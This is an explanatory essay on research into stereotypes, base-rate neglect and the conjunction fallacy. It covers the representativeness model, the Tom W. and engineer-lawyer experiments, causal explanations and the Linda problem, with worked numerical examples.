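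In the model, people then give representative types too much weight. Bordalo and colleagues consider several versions of this. One multiplies a type's true share by its ratio raised to a power, θ, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If θ is 0, people's beliefs are accurate, and the higher it is, the more they are distorted. Suppose your company's sales department has slightly more free-riders than the other departments do, and θ is 1:

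| Type | True share in sales | True share elsewhere | Ratio | Believed share in sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helper | .50 | .60 | 0.83 | .37 |
| Strategist | .30 | .30 | 1.00 | .27 |
| Free-rider | .20 | .10 | 2.00 | .36 |

The same calculation for the other departments gives a believed share of free-riders of only .05. Free-riders are really twice as common in Sales as in the other departments, but you would think they were more than seven times as common. Psychologists say such a stereotype has a "kernel of truth" because it correctly identifies which group has more free-riders but exaggerates the difference.

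If the types have the same order of frequency in two groups, as they do here, the most representative type of at least one group is not its most common. Stereotypes are more accurate when the groups are very different. For example, most Swedes are blond and most other Europeans are dark-haired, so each group's most representative hair colour is also its most common.

A group's stereotype also depends on which group it is compared with. The Irish may seem red-haired when compared with other Europeans, but Catholic when compared with the Scots, because they differ most from the Scots in religion.

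You might think that people are just confusing the chance that an Irish person has red hair with the chance that a red-haired person is Irish. But Ireland has a tiny share of the world's population, so the second figure is very small. Anyone who mixed up the two would therefore think that red hair was *rarer* in Ireland than it is. (Two of the authors, Gennaioli and Shleifer, had already used a similar idea in 2010 to explain conjunction errors.)

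### T-shirts and politics

To test whether the comparison group matters, Bordalo and colleagues showed people a picture of 25 cartoon girls beside 25 cartoon boys for 15 seconds. Thirteen of the girls wore purple T-shirts and 12 wore green. For some participants, the boys wore the same mix of colours. For the others, 12 boys wore blue instead of green, so only girls wore green. After a few unrelated questions, participants said which colour was most common in each group. The researchers also varied which colours they used for the shirts.

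Of the 301 participants, 35% wrongly chose the less common colour when the two groups matched, and 46% did when that colour was distinctive. On average, they also thought there were 0.54 more purple shirts than shirts of the other colour when the groups matched, but 0.72 fewer when they didn't. This reversal suggests that the difference wasn't just because three colours were more confusing than two, which would push answers towards 50%.

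The effect was less consistent across the whole series of experiments. It went in the predicted direction in five of the six samples that used designs like this one. In more complicated experiments, where the types had a natural order, it did so in only three of five samples, and the combined result was not quite statistically significant (p = .062).

The researchers then used two political surveys. One covered 45 moral questions, with answers from 1,174 liberals and 500 conservatives. The other was the American National Election Survey, from which they took 10 issues over several decades. For each question, they compared what liberals and conservatives actually thought with what people believed the typical liberal and conservative (or the Democratic and Republican parties) thought.

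People overestimated the difference in 109 of 111 cases. The average exaggeration was 0.62 points on a scale of six or seven points. For example, when conservatives rated how morally relevant it was whether someone had cared for a weak or vulnerable person, their average answer was 4.21 out of 6, but people thought it would be 3.15.

The model also predicts that beliefs about conservatives will depend on what liberals think. When liberals' true average was one point more conservative, people placed conservatives about 0.58 points *less* conservative, even after the researchers accounted for what conservatives really thought. The distortion was greatest where an extreme position was most distinctive, but it was still moderate. In the best version of the model, people forget only the two or so least representative positions, rather than thinking solely of the most representative one.

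The election survey is weaker evidence of exaggeration than the moral questions, because respondents said where the parties stood, and the researchers compared their answers with the views of ordinary liberals and conservatives. A party could well be more extreme than its supporters, and then some of the apparent exaggeration would be accurate.

### Rational beliefs, motives and accuracy

Economists have traditionally explained stereotypes as statistical discrimination, an idea that goes back to Phelps and Arrow in the early 1970s. In this account, an employer who can't observe a candidate's ability relies on the true average for the candidate's group. This may be unfair to the candidate, but the employer's belief about the group is correct. The political data are hard to reconcile with this account. If people's beliefs were rational in this sense, their errors wouldn't nearly all be in the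 same direction, and liberals' actual views wouldn't help you predict people's beliefs about conservatives once you knew conservatives' actual views.

Other researchers emphasise motives, arguing that people may hold a stereotype because it flatters their own group or justifies their power over another. Bordalo and colleagues accept that this matters in some important cases, but point out that many stereotypes flatter other groups, such as the belief that Asians are good at maths. Stereotypes can also follow changes in the world. For example, Americans thought of Jews as uneducated at the beginning of the twentieth century and as high achievers at the beginning of the twenty-first. In the political data, liberals and conservatives both exaggerated, so one side's hostility can't be the only cause.

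Still, a purely statistical account leaves out people's motives. Gershman and Cikara describe evidence that people are more likely to think of negative stereotypes about a group after one of its members has criticised them, and of positive ones after a member has praised them. Other studies found that people apply stereotypes more when their self-worth is low, and look for information that supports the stereotypes they already hold. An ideal statistician wouldn't have these habits, though Gershman and Cikara note that some of them could make sense for a person with limited time. Their model doesn't include them.

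Researchers disagree about how accurate stereotypes are. Bordalo and colleagues, drawing on work by the psychologist Lee Jussim and others, report that many studies of race and gender found roughly accurate beliefs, while others found that people overestimated or underestimated the real differences. The evidence of exaggeration is clearer for age and politics. Gershman and Cikara say that some stereotypes are moderately accurate but that more often they are not. Schneider's summary in 2004 was that "some stereotypes held by some people for some groups are sometimes accurate".

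Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as accurate. In the survey of moral questions, the true averages for the two groups accounted for 83% of the variation in beliefs about conservatives and 92% in beliefs about liberals. People had a very good idea of which questions liberals and conservatives answered differently, but they exaggerated the differences. Researchers would call these beliefs accurate if they looked at the correlation, but not if they looked at the size of the gap. A stereotype can also become accurate by affecting the group it describes. If employers expect little of a group and give its members worse jobs, they may end up with less experience.

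### Stereotypes with no real difference behind them

Representativeness can only exaggerate a difference that the observer has in memory. *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes* (Bai et al., 2022) shows how she could come to believe in a difference that doesn't exist, even without prejudice or a shortage of memory or attention.

Suppose you ask for a favour 40 times, each time choosing someone from one of four groups, and 90% of the people in every group would help. You don't know this, so you start by estimating the chance of help at one half for each group. You ask someone from the red group, and he helps. Your estimate for that group rises to two thirds, while the others stay at one half. You are now more likely to ask the red group again, and if another member helps, your estimate rises to three quarters.

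This is a sensible way to get help, and it allows for some exploration. In Thompson sampling, the standard method that Bai et al. used for the simulations, you choose each group with a probability equal to your estimate of the chance that it is the best one. But once the red group has treated you well, you have little reason to try the others and learn that they would have treated you just as well. Your estimate for the red group ends up accurate, while your estimates for the others stay too low.

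Bai et al. tested this with a game in which participants visited a fictional city and chose business partners from four groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. In the condition that matched the simulation, all the groups were 90% helpful and participants knew nothing about them beforehand. Participants who chose their own partners met their favourite group 22 times on average, and the others 10, 7 and 5 times. They estimated the four groups' success rates at 86, 67, 57 and 42 out of 100. Other participants met ten randomly assigned partners from each group, and their estimates were 93, 88, 83 and 76. These estimates differ partly because the researchers ranked each person's groups before averaging, so the relevant result is that the gap between the highest and lowest was wider for people who chose, at 44 points compared with 17.

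A second experiment, with 2,005 participants, found the same pattern but a smaller difference. Estimates were 84, 72, 62 and 52 among people who chose, and 90, 84, 77 and 68 among people who didn't. Some participants only saw the partners and results that another participant had got, and their estimates were spread at least as widely as those of people who chose (89, 75, 65 and 54). So the bias seems to come from the lopsided sample, and people don't need to feel responsible for that sample to show it.

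The false stereotypes depended on every group being a good choice. When the groups' success rates differed (10%, 30%, 50% and 90%), participants tended to find the best group, and their estimates were more accurate. Choosing sensibly can therefore cause more error when groups are the same than when they differ greatly.

In the experiments, chance decided which group each participant came to prefer, so the participants would not all have formed the same stereotype. Real stereotypes are often shared by millions of people. Bai et al. suggest that people may pass impressions like these to one another and to later generations, but their experiments did not test this.

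## Why base rates lose their weight

Even someone with accurate stereotypes can misjudge a person by ignoring how common each kind of person is. Much of the classic evidence comes from experiments in Kahneman and Tversky's *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973). They thought people judge by representativeness, so the more a man resembles a typical engineer, the more likely he seems to be one.

### Tom W.

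Kahneman and Tversky wrote a description of a graduate student called Tom W. He is intelligent but not very creative, likes neat systems, and writes dull prose with an occasional corny pun. He has little sympathy for other people but a deep moral sense.

One group of 69 people never saw the description. They estimated what percentage of first-year graduate students in the United States were in each of nine fields. Another 65 people read about Tom and ranked the fields by how similar he was to the typical student in each. Finally, 114 graduate students in psychology ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be studying them. They also learned that a psychologist had written the description while Tom was in high school, using projective tests, which involve interpreting a person's responses to ambiguous material. These are the average answers for five of the fields, with 1 as the most similar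 or most likely:

| Field | Estimated share of students | Similarity rank | Likelihood rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 7% | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Engineering | 9% | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Library science | 3% | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| Humanities and education | 20% | 7.2 | 7.6 |
| Social science and social work | 17% | 8.2 | 8.0 |

Across all nine fields, likelihood had a correlation of .97 with similarity and −.65 with the estimated base rates, so people tended to think Tom was less likely to be in the bigger fields. More than 95% of the psychology students thought he was more likely to study computer science than humanities or education, though humanities and education had about three times as many students.

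They could have been right if the description had been strong evidence. The prior odds were 20 to 7 against computer science, so the description would have to fit computer science students about three times as often as humanities students. But the psychology students didn't trust this kind of evidence. They estimated that projective tests would predict the right field only 23% of the time, compared with 53% for high-school students' own reports of their interests and plans.

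Kahneman and Tversky then varied how much people trusted the evidence. Participants read five short descriptions of ninth-grade boys who were now graduate students. Some heard that students like themselves predicted the field correctly in about 55% of such cases, and others heard 27%. The group told 27% was less confident in its first choices (.56 against .70 on average), but its rankings matched the base rates about as weakly, with an average correlation of .16 against .13 in the other group.

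Afterwards, the participants ranked the fields for Don, knowing only that he had been in the same study and was now a graduate student. This time their rankings correlated .74 with the base rates. They had known the base rates all along but stopped using them when they had a description.

### Engineers and lawyers

In the Tom W. experiment, people had to think of the base rates themselves. In the next one, Kahneman and Tversky supplied them. They told participants that psychologists had interviewed 30 engineers and 70 lawyers and written a short description of each. Participants read five of the descriptions, supposedly picked at random, and gave the probability that each man was an engineer. They could earn a bonus for matching the answers of expert judges. A second group read the same descriptions but heard that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers.

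One description was of Jack, a careful, ambitious 45-year-old who takes no interest in politics and spends his free time on carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles. Suppose that engineers are four times as likely as lawyers to fit this description. In the pool with 30 engineers, the odds that Jack is an engineer are 3/7 × 4, or 12 to 7, a probability of .63. In the pool with 70 engineers, they are 7/3 × 4, or 28 to 3, a probability of .90. Someone who ignores the proportion of engineers in the pool would answer .80 in both cases.

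Nobody knows the true likelihood ratio for Jack, but whatever it is, the odds that he is an engineer should be 5.44 times as high in the pool with 70 engineers as in the pool with 30, because 7/3 is 5.44 times 3/7. But the average answer was 50% among the 85 people who heard that there were 30 engineers and 55% among the 86 who heard that there were 70, which makes the odds only about 1.2 times as high. The difference was statistically reliable.

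The participants also judged a man about whom they had no information. For him, they typically answered 30% or 70%, depending on the pool.

### Putting a number on the neglect

Researchers often describe partial neglect with a weighted form of Bayes' rule:

log(posterior odds) = a × log(prior odds) + b × log(likelihood ratio)

If a and b are both 1, this is ordinary Bayes' rule, because adding logarithms is the same as multiplying odds. If a is less than 1, the person is neglecting base rates. If b is less than 1, she is making too little of the evidence, which researchers call conservatism. For Jack, with b at 1, the formula gives:

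| Pool | a = 1 (Bayes' rule) | a = .5 | a = 0 (ignores the pool) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 engineers, 70 lawyers | .63 | .72 | .80 |
| 70 engineers, 30 lawyers | .90 | .86 | .80 |

You can't work out the weights from a single answer. Someone who says .72 in the first pool may be giving the base rate half its proper weight, or giving it full weight and overrating the description, with b at about 1.3. Howe and colleagues point out that this is a general problem when experimenters use one stated base rate and one piece of evidence. Comparing two pools cancels out the likelihood ratio, and the odds should then differ by a factor of 5.44 to the power of a. If you take the averages of 50% and 55% at face value, a is about .12.

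But the value of a can't be a fixed feature of how these people think, since they gave the base rate its full weight when they had no description. The formula measures how much people neglect the base rate in a given problem, but it doesn't explain why the neglect varies.

### What character types could explain

According to the character-type explanation, people who read Jack's description think of a type, perhaps "the tinkerer", and the type suggests an occupation to them. The experimenter's 30:70 split is of engineers and lawyers, not tinkerers, so they have no obvious point at which to use it.

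The split between engineers and lawyers does matter, though. Suppose that 60% of engineers and 15% of lawyers are tinkerers. In the first pool, with 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, about 18 engineers and 10.5 lawyers are tinkerers, so 63% of the tinkerers are engineers. In the second pool, with 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, the numbers are 42 and 4.5, so 90% are. If you judge by the share of tinkerers you have met who were engineers, you will give the same answer for both pools.

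In the formula for the character-type model, this mistake is failing to adjust P(engineer | tinkerer) for the situation, which here is the pool Jack came from. You could make it even if you were certain that Jack is a tinkerer, so it doesn't depend on how common the types are.

The explanation predicts that people will ignore the pool when a description calls up a type and use it when there is no description, and the results match both predictions. It also suggests that people will use base rates for outcomes that don't have stereotypes, as Kahneman and Tversky expected. They argued that if you have to guess whether a student will win a fellowship, you probably think of a cutoff on a scale of ability, and you can work out the cutoff from the percentage of students who win. They left this for others to test. They also expected very extreme base rates to have some effect even when people had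 clear stereotypes.

The description of Dick, another man in the experiment, is a better test. He is 30, married with no children, able, motivated, popular with his colleagues and likely to succeed. Kahneman and Tversky wrote this to reveal nothing about his occupation, so the likelihood ratio is 1. People should have answered 30% or 70%, depending on their group, as they did with no description, but the median answer was 50% in both groups.

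This is awkward for the simplest version of the explanation. Dick may remind you of a type, such as the promising young professional, but that type doesn't suggest either occupation, so you might be expected to use the proportions of engineers and lawyers in the pool. The explanation predicts 50% only if people treat the type as the only source of an answer, even when it favours neither occupation. People may do this, but they would also get a tie if they compared Dick directly with a typical engineer and a typical lawyer, without thinking of a type at all. Many people also say 50% when they have no idea.

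### Numbers that don't fit the story

Another explanation is that people reason about causes. In his MIT doctoral thesis, *The Role of Temporal Factors and Prior Knowledge in Causal Learning*, Krynski (2006) argued that people faced with a problem like this build a rough causal model, put the numbers they have into it, and work out the answer. They seem to neglect base rates when one of the numbers has no place in the model. Krynski later published this work with his supervisor, Joshua Tenenbaum.

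In Krynski's version of a well-known medical problem, 2% of women at a routine screening have breast cancer. Most women with cancer get a positive mammogram, and so do 6% of women without it. Out of 100 women, about 2 therefore have cancer and test positive, and about 6 test positive without having it, so a woman who tests positive has about a 25% chance of having cancer. Krynski gave the problem to airport passengers and MIT students. Of the 76 people who answered this version, 16 got it right, and 19 gave an answer so high that he counted it as base-rate neglect.

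Most of those 19 said 94%. They apparently took the 6% to mean that 6% of positive results are wrong, when it means that 6% of healthy women test positive. Krynski thought they might have found the figure hard to interpret because it described positive results that had no cause.

So he told another group that 6% of women without cancer had a harmless cyst that looked like a tumour on the X-ray, which gave the false positives a cause. The arithmetic was the same, but 31 of the 79 people got it right and only 3 neglected the base rate. The statement that 2% of women had cancer was identical in both versions, which suggests that people had struggled with the false-positive rate instead.

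He found a bigger difference with a problem about taxis. In a city where 85% of cabs are Green and 15% are Blue, a witness to an accident says the cab was Blue. Tests show that the witness identifies 80% of cabs of each colour correctly. The probability that the cab was Blue is 41%, but only 2 of 23 people gave that answer, and 10 answered 80% or more. In a version where the errors came from faded paint, which made 20% of each company's cabs look like the other's, 11 of 24 people were right and only 2 neglected the base rate.

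Krynski suggested that people may have assumed the witness knew most cabs were Green, and so would say "Blue" only if he had a good look. The witness would then have already taken the base rate into account. Krynski accepted that this was speculation, and that his new versions of the problems might simply have been clearer or more engaging. Even in those versions, which added the cysts and the faded paint, fewer than half the participants got the right answer.

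More surprisingly, he claims that people are sometimes right to ignore a base rate. In one experiment, 152 students read about a CIA team. Some read that the mission needed women, so most of the team were women and therefore most were short. Others read that the mission needed short people, so most of the team were short and therefore most were women. The students then judged whether the men on the team would be shorter than the average man, or whether the tall members were more likely than other tall agents to be women.

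Suppose that most members of a CIA team are short and only a few are men. If the CIA was looking for women, the men should be of ordinary height, so you can ignore the fact that most of the team is short. If it was looking for short people, the men are probably short too. In every version, the most common answer was the one that followed from this causal reasoning, although the percentages and the people were much the same.

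Krynski applied this idea to the engineers and lawyers. If you think personality leads people into careers, you might decide that once you know Jack's personality, it doesn't matter which group of people the psychologists interviewed. This would also explain why people said 50% for Dick, whose personality doesn't suggest either career.

But by the same reasoning, the pool should usually matter. If the psychologists set out to find 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, they chose people for their occupations, just as the CIA chose people for their height. The split is then evidence about Jack's occupation even when you know his personality. Krynski's defence works only if the participants imagined that the psychologists had found their interviewees in some other way. He noted that the story leaves out how the interviewees were found.

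People's answers can also change when the numbers stay the same. The review *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* describes experiments in which Macchi slightly reworded the question to focus on either the base rate or the facts about the particular case. People neglected the base rate less when the question focused on it, and more when it focused on the case. They also answer better when a problem counts people, like the 10,000 in the drug-test example, than when it uses percentages. Krynski thinks this is mainly because counts make the arithmetic simpler.

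### Does the base rate apply?

The 30:70 split gives the right prior odds only if Jack's description was picked at random. In *Presentation and Content*, Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988) asked whether people generally neglect base rates or whether this neglect depends on how they mentally represent the problem. They returned to the engineer-lawyer problem because they considered random sampling crucial to seeing it as a matter of revising a probability.

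Suppose you suspect that the experimenter chose the five descriptions to include about as many engineers as lawyers. Your prior odds for each man would then be about even, whatever the experimenter said about the pool. In both groups, you would correctly give Jack an 80% chance of being an engineer and Dick a 50% chance. For the man with no description, you would remember that he was picked at random and say 30% or 70%, depending on your group.

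So a suspicious participant who followed Bayes' rule perfectly could give almost exactly the answers that Kahneman and Tversky took as evidence of neglect. Experimenters can test this by letting people watch someone draw the descriptions at random. If suspicion is the cause, people should then use the base rate. Howe and colleagues, citing Mandel, note that experimenters rarely measure what participants believe beforehand and usually assume that participants accept the stated base rate.

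Suspicion is a less convincing explanation of the Tom W. results, since nobody in that study had to trust an experimenter's figures. A participant might still think that a psychologist would choose Tom because he was unusual, but that alone would be no reason to think he was unusual in a way that favoured computer science.

Researchers also disagree about when you ought to adopt a base rate as your probability. Koehler discussed this in a critical article about base rate research in 1996, and several scholars replied, including the philosopher Isaac Levi. In *Fallacy and controversy about base rates* (1996), Levi argued that Koehler had paid too little attention to the difference between being allowed to use a base rate as your probability and being required to. Levi also thought that it matters which group the base rate describes and how precise it is, and that sometimes you may not have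 a definite probability.

Krynski gives the example of a doctor who has breast cancer figures for 40-year-old women. The patient is a 45-year-old vegetarian whose aunt had the disease. No survey covers people exactly like her, so the doctor has to adjust the figures using what they know about age, genes and diet.

This objection does little to excuse the answers about Jack, because the experimenter said which 100 people he came from. It matters more for your colleague who missed the deadline. You could ask how common free-riders are in your office, in your profession or among people in their first year of a job, and get three different answers. If you then pay little attention to any of them, it is harder to say you made a mistake.

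### Using one number at a time

As with the 100 people guessing about your colleague, the average answer can be one that nobody gave. Bordalo, Conlon and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use Statistics*, looked at the whole spread of answers. They gave each online participant one of two problems with the same numbers. In the first, a computer has a 25% chance of picking urn A and a 75% chance of picking urn B. Urn A is 80% green balls and urn B is 20% green. The computer draws a green ball, and you have to say how likely it is to have come from urn A. The second is a version of the taxi problem, in which 25% of cabs are Green and the witness is right 80% of the time.

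The correct answer to both the urn problem and the taxi problem is 57%. The average answer to the urn problem was close, at 52%, but hardly anyone gave an answer near 57%. Many people said 25% (the base rate), many said 80% (the likelihood), and many said 50%. In the taxi problem, far more people said 80%, and the cluster at 50% almost disappeared. When the same people answered both kinds of problem, many switched from the base rate for urns to the likelihood for taxis.

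In the weighted formula, someone who says 25% has a = 1 and b = 0, and someone who says 80% has a = 0 and b = 1. Kahneman and Tversky reported medians and averages for their groups, so the answers about the engineers and lawyers may also have been a mixture. If seven people in eight said 50% for every man and the eighth followed Bayes' rule, the average for a description like Dick's would be 47.5% in one group and 52.5% in the other, the same five-point difference that they found overall.

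Bordalo and colleagues explain these answers by selective attention. People notice a striking feature of the problem, answer with the number that goes with it, and neglect the rest. Contrast is one thing that makes a feature striking, and the researchers measure it as the difference between the numbers for the two hypotheses divided by their sum. In the urn problem, the base rates are .25 and .75, so their contrast is .50. The chances of a green ball are .80 and .20, so their contrast is .60. The full calculation compares .25 × .80 = .20 with .75 × .20 = .15, and the contrast is only .14. The correct method is the least striking because the base rates and the chances of a green ball favour opposite hypotheses.

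The other influence is prominence, meaning how strongly the wording brings a feature to mind. When Bordalo and colleagues described the urns in a way that emphasised whether the ball's colour matched its urn, more people answered with the likelihood. They found that this kind of matching accounts for almost all of the difference between the urn and taxi problems. When they left the other hypothesis out of the question, many people multiplied the base rate by the likelihood, which would give 20% in the urn problem.

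Contrast alone doesn't explain the answers about Dick. His description fits engineers and lawyers equally well, so its contrast is zero, while the contrast of a 30:70 split is .40. On that measure, people should have noticed the split. The theory can still work if a description of a person is so prominent that people answer from it anyway, but Bordalo and colleagues measure prominence and don't explain where it comes from. Character types, or something like them, could explain why a few sentences about a person attract so much attention.

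### Neglect without a person

People neglect base rates even in problems that don't depend on character types, so they can't be a necessary part of the explanation. Urn problems have no person to classify, and the taxi problem asks about the colour of a cab. A mammogram problem involves a woman, but solving it doesn't require a stereotype of women with cancer.

In the first experiment by Howe and colleagues, people supplied their own base rates. The 107 participants in the main condition looked at a picture of a bag of red and blue chips and drew a bar chart of how likely they thought each proportion of red was, from 0% to 100%. They then saw four red chips and one blue one, and drew the chart again. The researchers calculated how much each person's first chart influenced the second, and found that most people had almost completely ignored it. People also gave the new evidence somewhat less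 weight than they should have, though those who neglected their starting beliefs most did not consistently underweight the evidence more or less than the others.

Participants who were unsure about the bag should already have shown that by spreading the bars of their first chart widely, so their uncertainty isn't a reason to discount the chart a second time. In two further experiments, the researchers told participants what to expect before they saw any chips. People still neglected this information to some extent, but less than they had neglected their own guesses.

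Base rate neglect adds up when you learn about something gradually. If you give too little weight to your previous opinion each time you get new evidence, the order of the evidence will affect your conclusion. Ashinoff, Buck and colleagues (2022) studied this in *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating*, using an urn of coloured beads and varying the order of the colours.

Suppose you start with even odds that your colleague is careless. She misses a deadline, which is four times as likely if she is careless, and later does a very thorough job on a report, which is four times as likely if she isn't. Under Bayes' rule the two cancel out and you are back at .50. If you give your previous opinion only half its weight each time (a = .5), you end up at .33. If the good report had come first, you would end up at .67. The same thing would happen in judgements about beads,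 so it isn't specific to judging people, though it can look like a tendency to judge them by their latest act.

A character type can still affect *which* answer people give when they neglect the base rate. Something leads them from Tom's puns and neat systems to computer science, and experiments with beads can't show what it is. Types might also make neglect worse, as describing the evidence as a witness's report seems to do. Researchers could test this by giving people the same 30:70 split as either the share of engineers in the pool or the share of tinkerers. If people neglect the split because it isn't about the type they have in mind, they should use it much more when it is about tinkerers. If they neglect it because the description takes up all their attention, they should use it about equally in both cases.

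## Why a more detailed description can seem more probable

Showing that someone has neglected a base rate is hard because you first have to settle which base rate they should have used. The conjunction error doesn't have this problem. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so a woman can't be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller, whatever you know about her. An experimenter can therefore spot the error without knowing any of the true probabilities.

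### The Linda problem

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described a fictional woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and went on anti-nuclear demonstrations. They wrote the description to fit an active feminist and not a bank teller.

In one study, 88 students ranked eight classes of people by how closely Linda resembled a typical member. Of these students, 85% ranked "feminist" above "bank teller and feminist", and that above "bank teller". This order is reasonable, since adding feminism does make the teller more like Linda. But people who ranked the same classes by the *probability* that Linda belonged to them put them in almost the same order (a correlation of .98 between the average ranks).

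Tversky and Kahneman then tried several ways to help people notice the mistake:

| Task | People | Share who judged "feminist teller" more probable |
|---|---|---|
| Rank eight statements (students with no training in statistics) | 88 | 89% |
| Rank eight statements (doctoral students in decision science) | 32 | 85% |
| Choose between the two statements | 142 | 85% |
| Rate both statements on a nine-point scale | 119 | 82% |
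| The same, with "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 75 | 57% |
| Choose one statement to bet on, to win $10 | 60 | 56% |
| Rate both statements (graduate students who had taken statistics) | 64 | 36% |

Another 58 students read an argument for each answer, and 65% preferred the argument that Linda resembles a feminist more than a bank teller. But when the researchers described Linda only as a "31-year-old woman", almost everyone ranked the statements correctly.

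The pattern also appears when nobody sees both statements. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, surveyed 2,058 American adults, each of whom rated only one of the two. On a six-point scale, the average was 2.43 for "bank teller" and 3.38 for "bank teller and active in the feminist movement". (The same people did make some use of the proportions of engineers and lawyers, so the Linda result has held up better than that one.)

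### Did people misread the question?

If you see "bank teller" next to "bank teller and feminist", you might take the first to mean a bank teller who *isn't* a feminist, and it could then be reasonable to think the second more probable. Tversky and Kahneman added "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" to the first description to rule this out, and 57% of participants still made the error.

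Mascarenhas (2016), in *The role of linguistic interpretation in human failures of reasoning*, suggests another reading that those words wouldn't rule out. People may take "bank teller" to mean "she is a bank teller, and I can't tell whether she is a feminist". After reading about Linda, they think they can tell, so they resist the statement.

Misreadings like these probably raise the error rate. Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, review experiments that offered "bank teller and not a feminist" as a third option, or that used bets and made the meaning of "and" clear. The error rate fell, but only to between 10% and 50%. Charness, Karni and Levin (2009), in *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, also found fewer errors when they gave people a small incentive to answer correctly. But in the survey by Toubia and colleagues, each person saw only one of the two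 statements, so a contrast between them can't explain the answers.

Another objection is that people reason better about counts than about the probability of a single event. Tversky and Kahneman tested this in 1983 with a health survey instead of with Linda. When they asked what percentage of the men surveyed had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 *and* had had one, 65% of people gave the second a higher figure. When they asked for the number of men out of 100 instead, only 25% made this error. The error rate fell to 11% if people also had to estimate how many of the 100 were over 55 before answering the second question.

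Later researchers reworded the Linda problem to use counts, for example by asking how many of 100 women who fit the description are bank tellers. According to Costello and Watts, the error rate typically falls from over 80% to between 20% and 40%. Gigerenzer took such results to mean that the mind is built to handle frequencies. Tversky and Kahneman thought that counting helps people picture one group inside another. The health survey gives their explanation some support, because asking about the over-55s first cut the error rate from 65% to 31% even when the questions were in percentages.

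The dispute went on for years. The online essay *So you think you're a Bayesian* describes a later experiment by Kahneman that also supported his explanation, and Hertwig's objection that participants may have read "and" as "or".

### Activists and conventional women

Suppose that women come in two types, activist and conventional, and that within each type a woman's job has no connection with whether she is a feminist. The numbers are only illustrative:

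| | Activist | Conventional |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | .1 | .9 |
| Chance of fitting Linda's description | .5 | .02 |
| Chance of being a bank teller | .01 | .02 |
| Chance of being a feminist | .9 | .2 |

Out of 100,000 women, 5,000 activists and 1,800 conventional women fit the description. These 6,800 women include 86 bank tellers (50 activists and 36 conventional women), about 52 of whom are feminists. So the probability that Linda is a bank teller is .0126, and the probability that she is a feminist bank teller is .0077. Someone who uses the character-type model correctly won't judge the second more probable than the first.

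Of the 100,000 women, 1,900 are bank tellers, and 86 of those tellers (.045) fit the description. Only 450 are feminist bank tellers, but 52 of them (.116) fit it. The description therefore fits "feminist teller" more than twice as well as "teller", although "teller" is more probable. Anyone who reports the fit when asked for the probability will make the conjunction error.

The other simple shortcuts still make "teller" more probable than "feminist teller". If you treat the two types as equally common, you get .0104 for "teller" and .0088 for "feminist teller". If you assume that Linda is definitely an activist, you get .010 and .009. Both shortcuts do overstate how probable it is that a teller like Linda is a feminist.

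Paron and Wachter (2025) use memory to explain why people report the fit. In their model, people judge a hypothesis less probable if it could easily go with some other evidence, even though that has no bearing on the question. "Bank teller" seems a worse answer than "feminist bank teller" because it brings to mind the 1,814 tellers who are unlike Linda, while "feminist bank teller" brings to mind only 398 women unlike her.

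### Representativeness as a measure of evidence

Tversky and Kahneman measured representativeness by asking people to judge it, and showed that these judgments can differ from people's beliefs about frequency. In one study, 65% of people said that divorcing more than four times was more representative of a Hollywood actress than voting Democratic, but 83% of another group said that more Hollywood actresses vote Democratic than divorce more than four times. Critics said that representativeness was too vague to explain anything without a definition.

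Tenenbaum and Griffiths (2001), in *The Rational Basis of Representativeness*, proposed a definition:

representativeness of evidence E for hypothesis H = log [ P(E | H) / P(E | H is false) ]

This is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which is similar to the ratio Bordalo and colleagues use for groups. It measures how far the evidence should change the odds of the hypothesis. For example, a fair coin is exactly as likely to give five heads in a row as any particular mixed sequence, such as three heads and two tails in a given order. But if the coin might instead be two-headed or biased towards heads, five heads can cut the odds that it is fair to about 6% of what they were, while the mixed sequence can raise them by about 80%.

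In the example with the two types, Linda's description lowers the probability that she is a bank teller from .019 to .0126, because conventional women are more often tellers. It raises the probability that she is a feminist teller from .0045 to .0077. The description therefore supports "feminist teller" but not "bank teller".

This measure also explains some judgements that fit alone doesn't. Tenenbaum and Griffiths asked 135 students how well different sets of three birds represented birds in general. The students gave a robin, an eagle and a seagull 6.3 out of 10, but gave three robins only 5.1, even though people think a robin is a very typical bird and three robins should therefore have the best fit. Three robins are weaker evidence for "birds" because they would also be good evidence for "robins".

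For coin sequences, the measure matched people's judgements a little better than a similarity model did (correlations of .94 and .92). For sets of mammals, the best similarity model had the higher correlation (.88 against .80), though the difference wasn't statistically significant. These tests are about what makes something a good example, and they don't explain why people would give the same answer when asked about probability.

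Crupi, Fitelson and Tentori (2008), in *Probability, confirmation, and the conjunction fallacy*, argue that people who make the error are usually following a sound judgement of how much the evidence supports each statement. Philosophers call this support confirmation. They still count the answer as an error, because support isn't the same as probability. They also show that their result doesn't depend on which standard measure of support is used.

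Their account predicts that the error depends on how strongly Linda's description supports the added detail, rather than on how probable the detail is. Linda very probably owns a pair of scissors, since nearly every woman does, but her description is no evidence for it. Adding "who owns scissors" to "bank teller" therefore shouldn't make the statement seem more probable, whereas adding that she is a feminist should. Tentori, Crupi and Russo (2013) varied the probability of the added detail separately from the support for it in four studies, and the results consistently favoured support as the explanation.

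Schupbach tested the account in three experiments in *Is the conjunction fallacy tied to probabilistic confirmation?* (2012). He found cases where the evidence supported the longer statement more but people tended not to make the error, and concluded that support has at most a weak effect on the error. Defenders of the account replied that his results didn't undermine it, and they added new data.

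### A different picture for each answer

In the model in Gennaioli and Shleifer's *What Comes to Mind* (2010), people can't think of every case that a statement covers, so they judge the statement by how probable a stereotypical case is. The stereotypical case is the one whose details best predict the statement, and it may be rare. This explains the error without assuming that people confuse probability with anything else.

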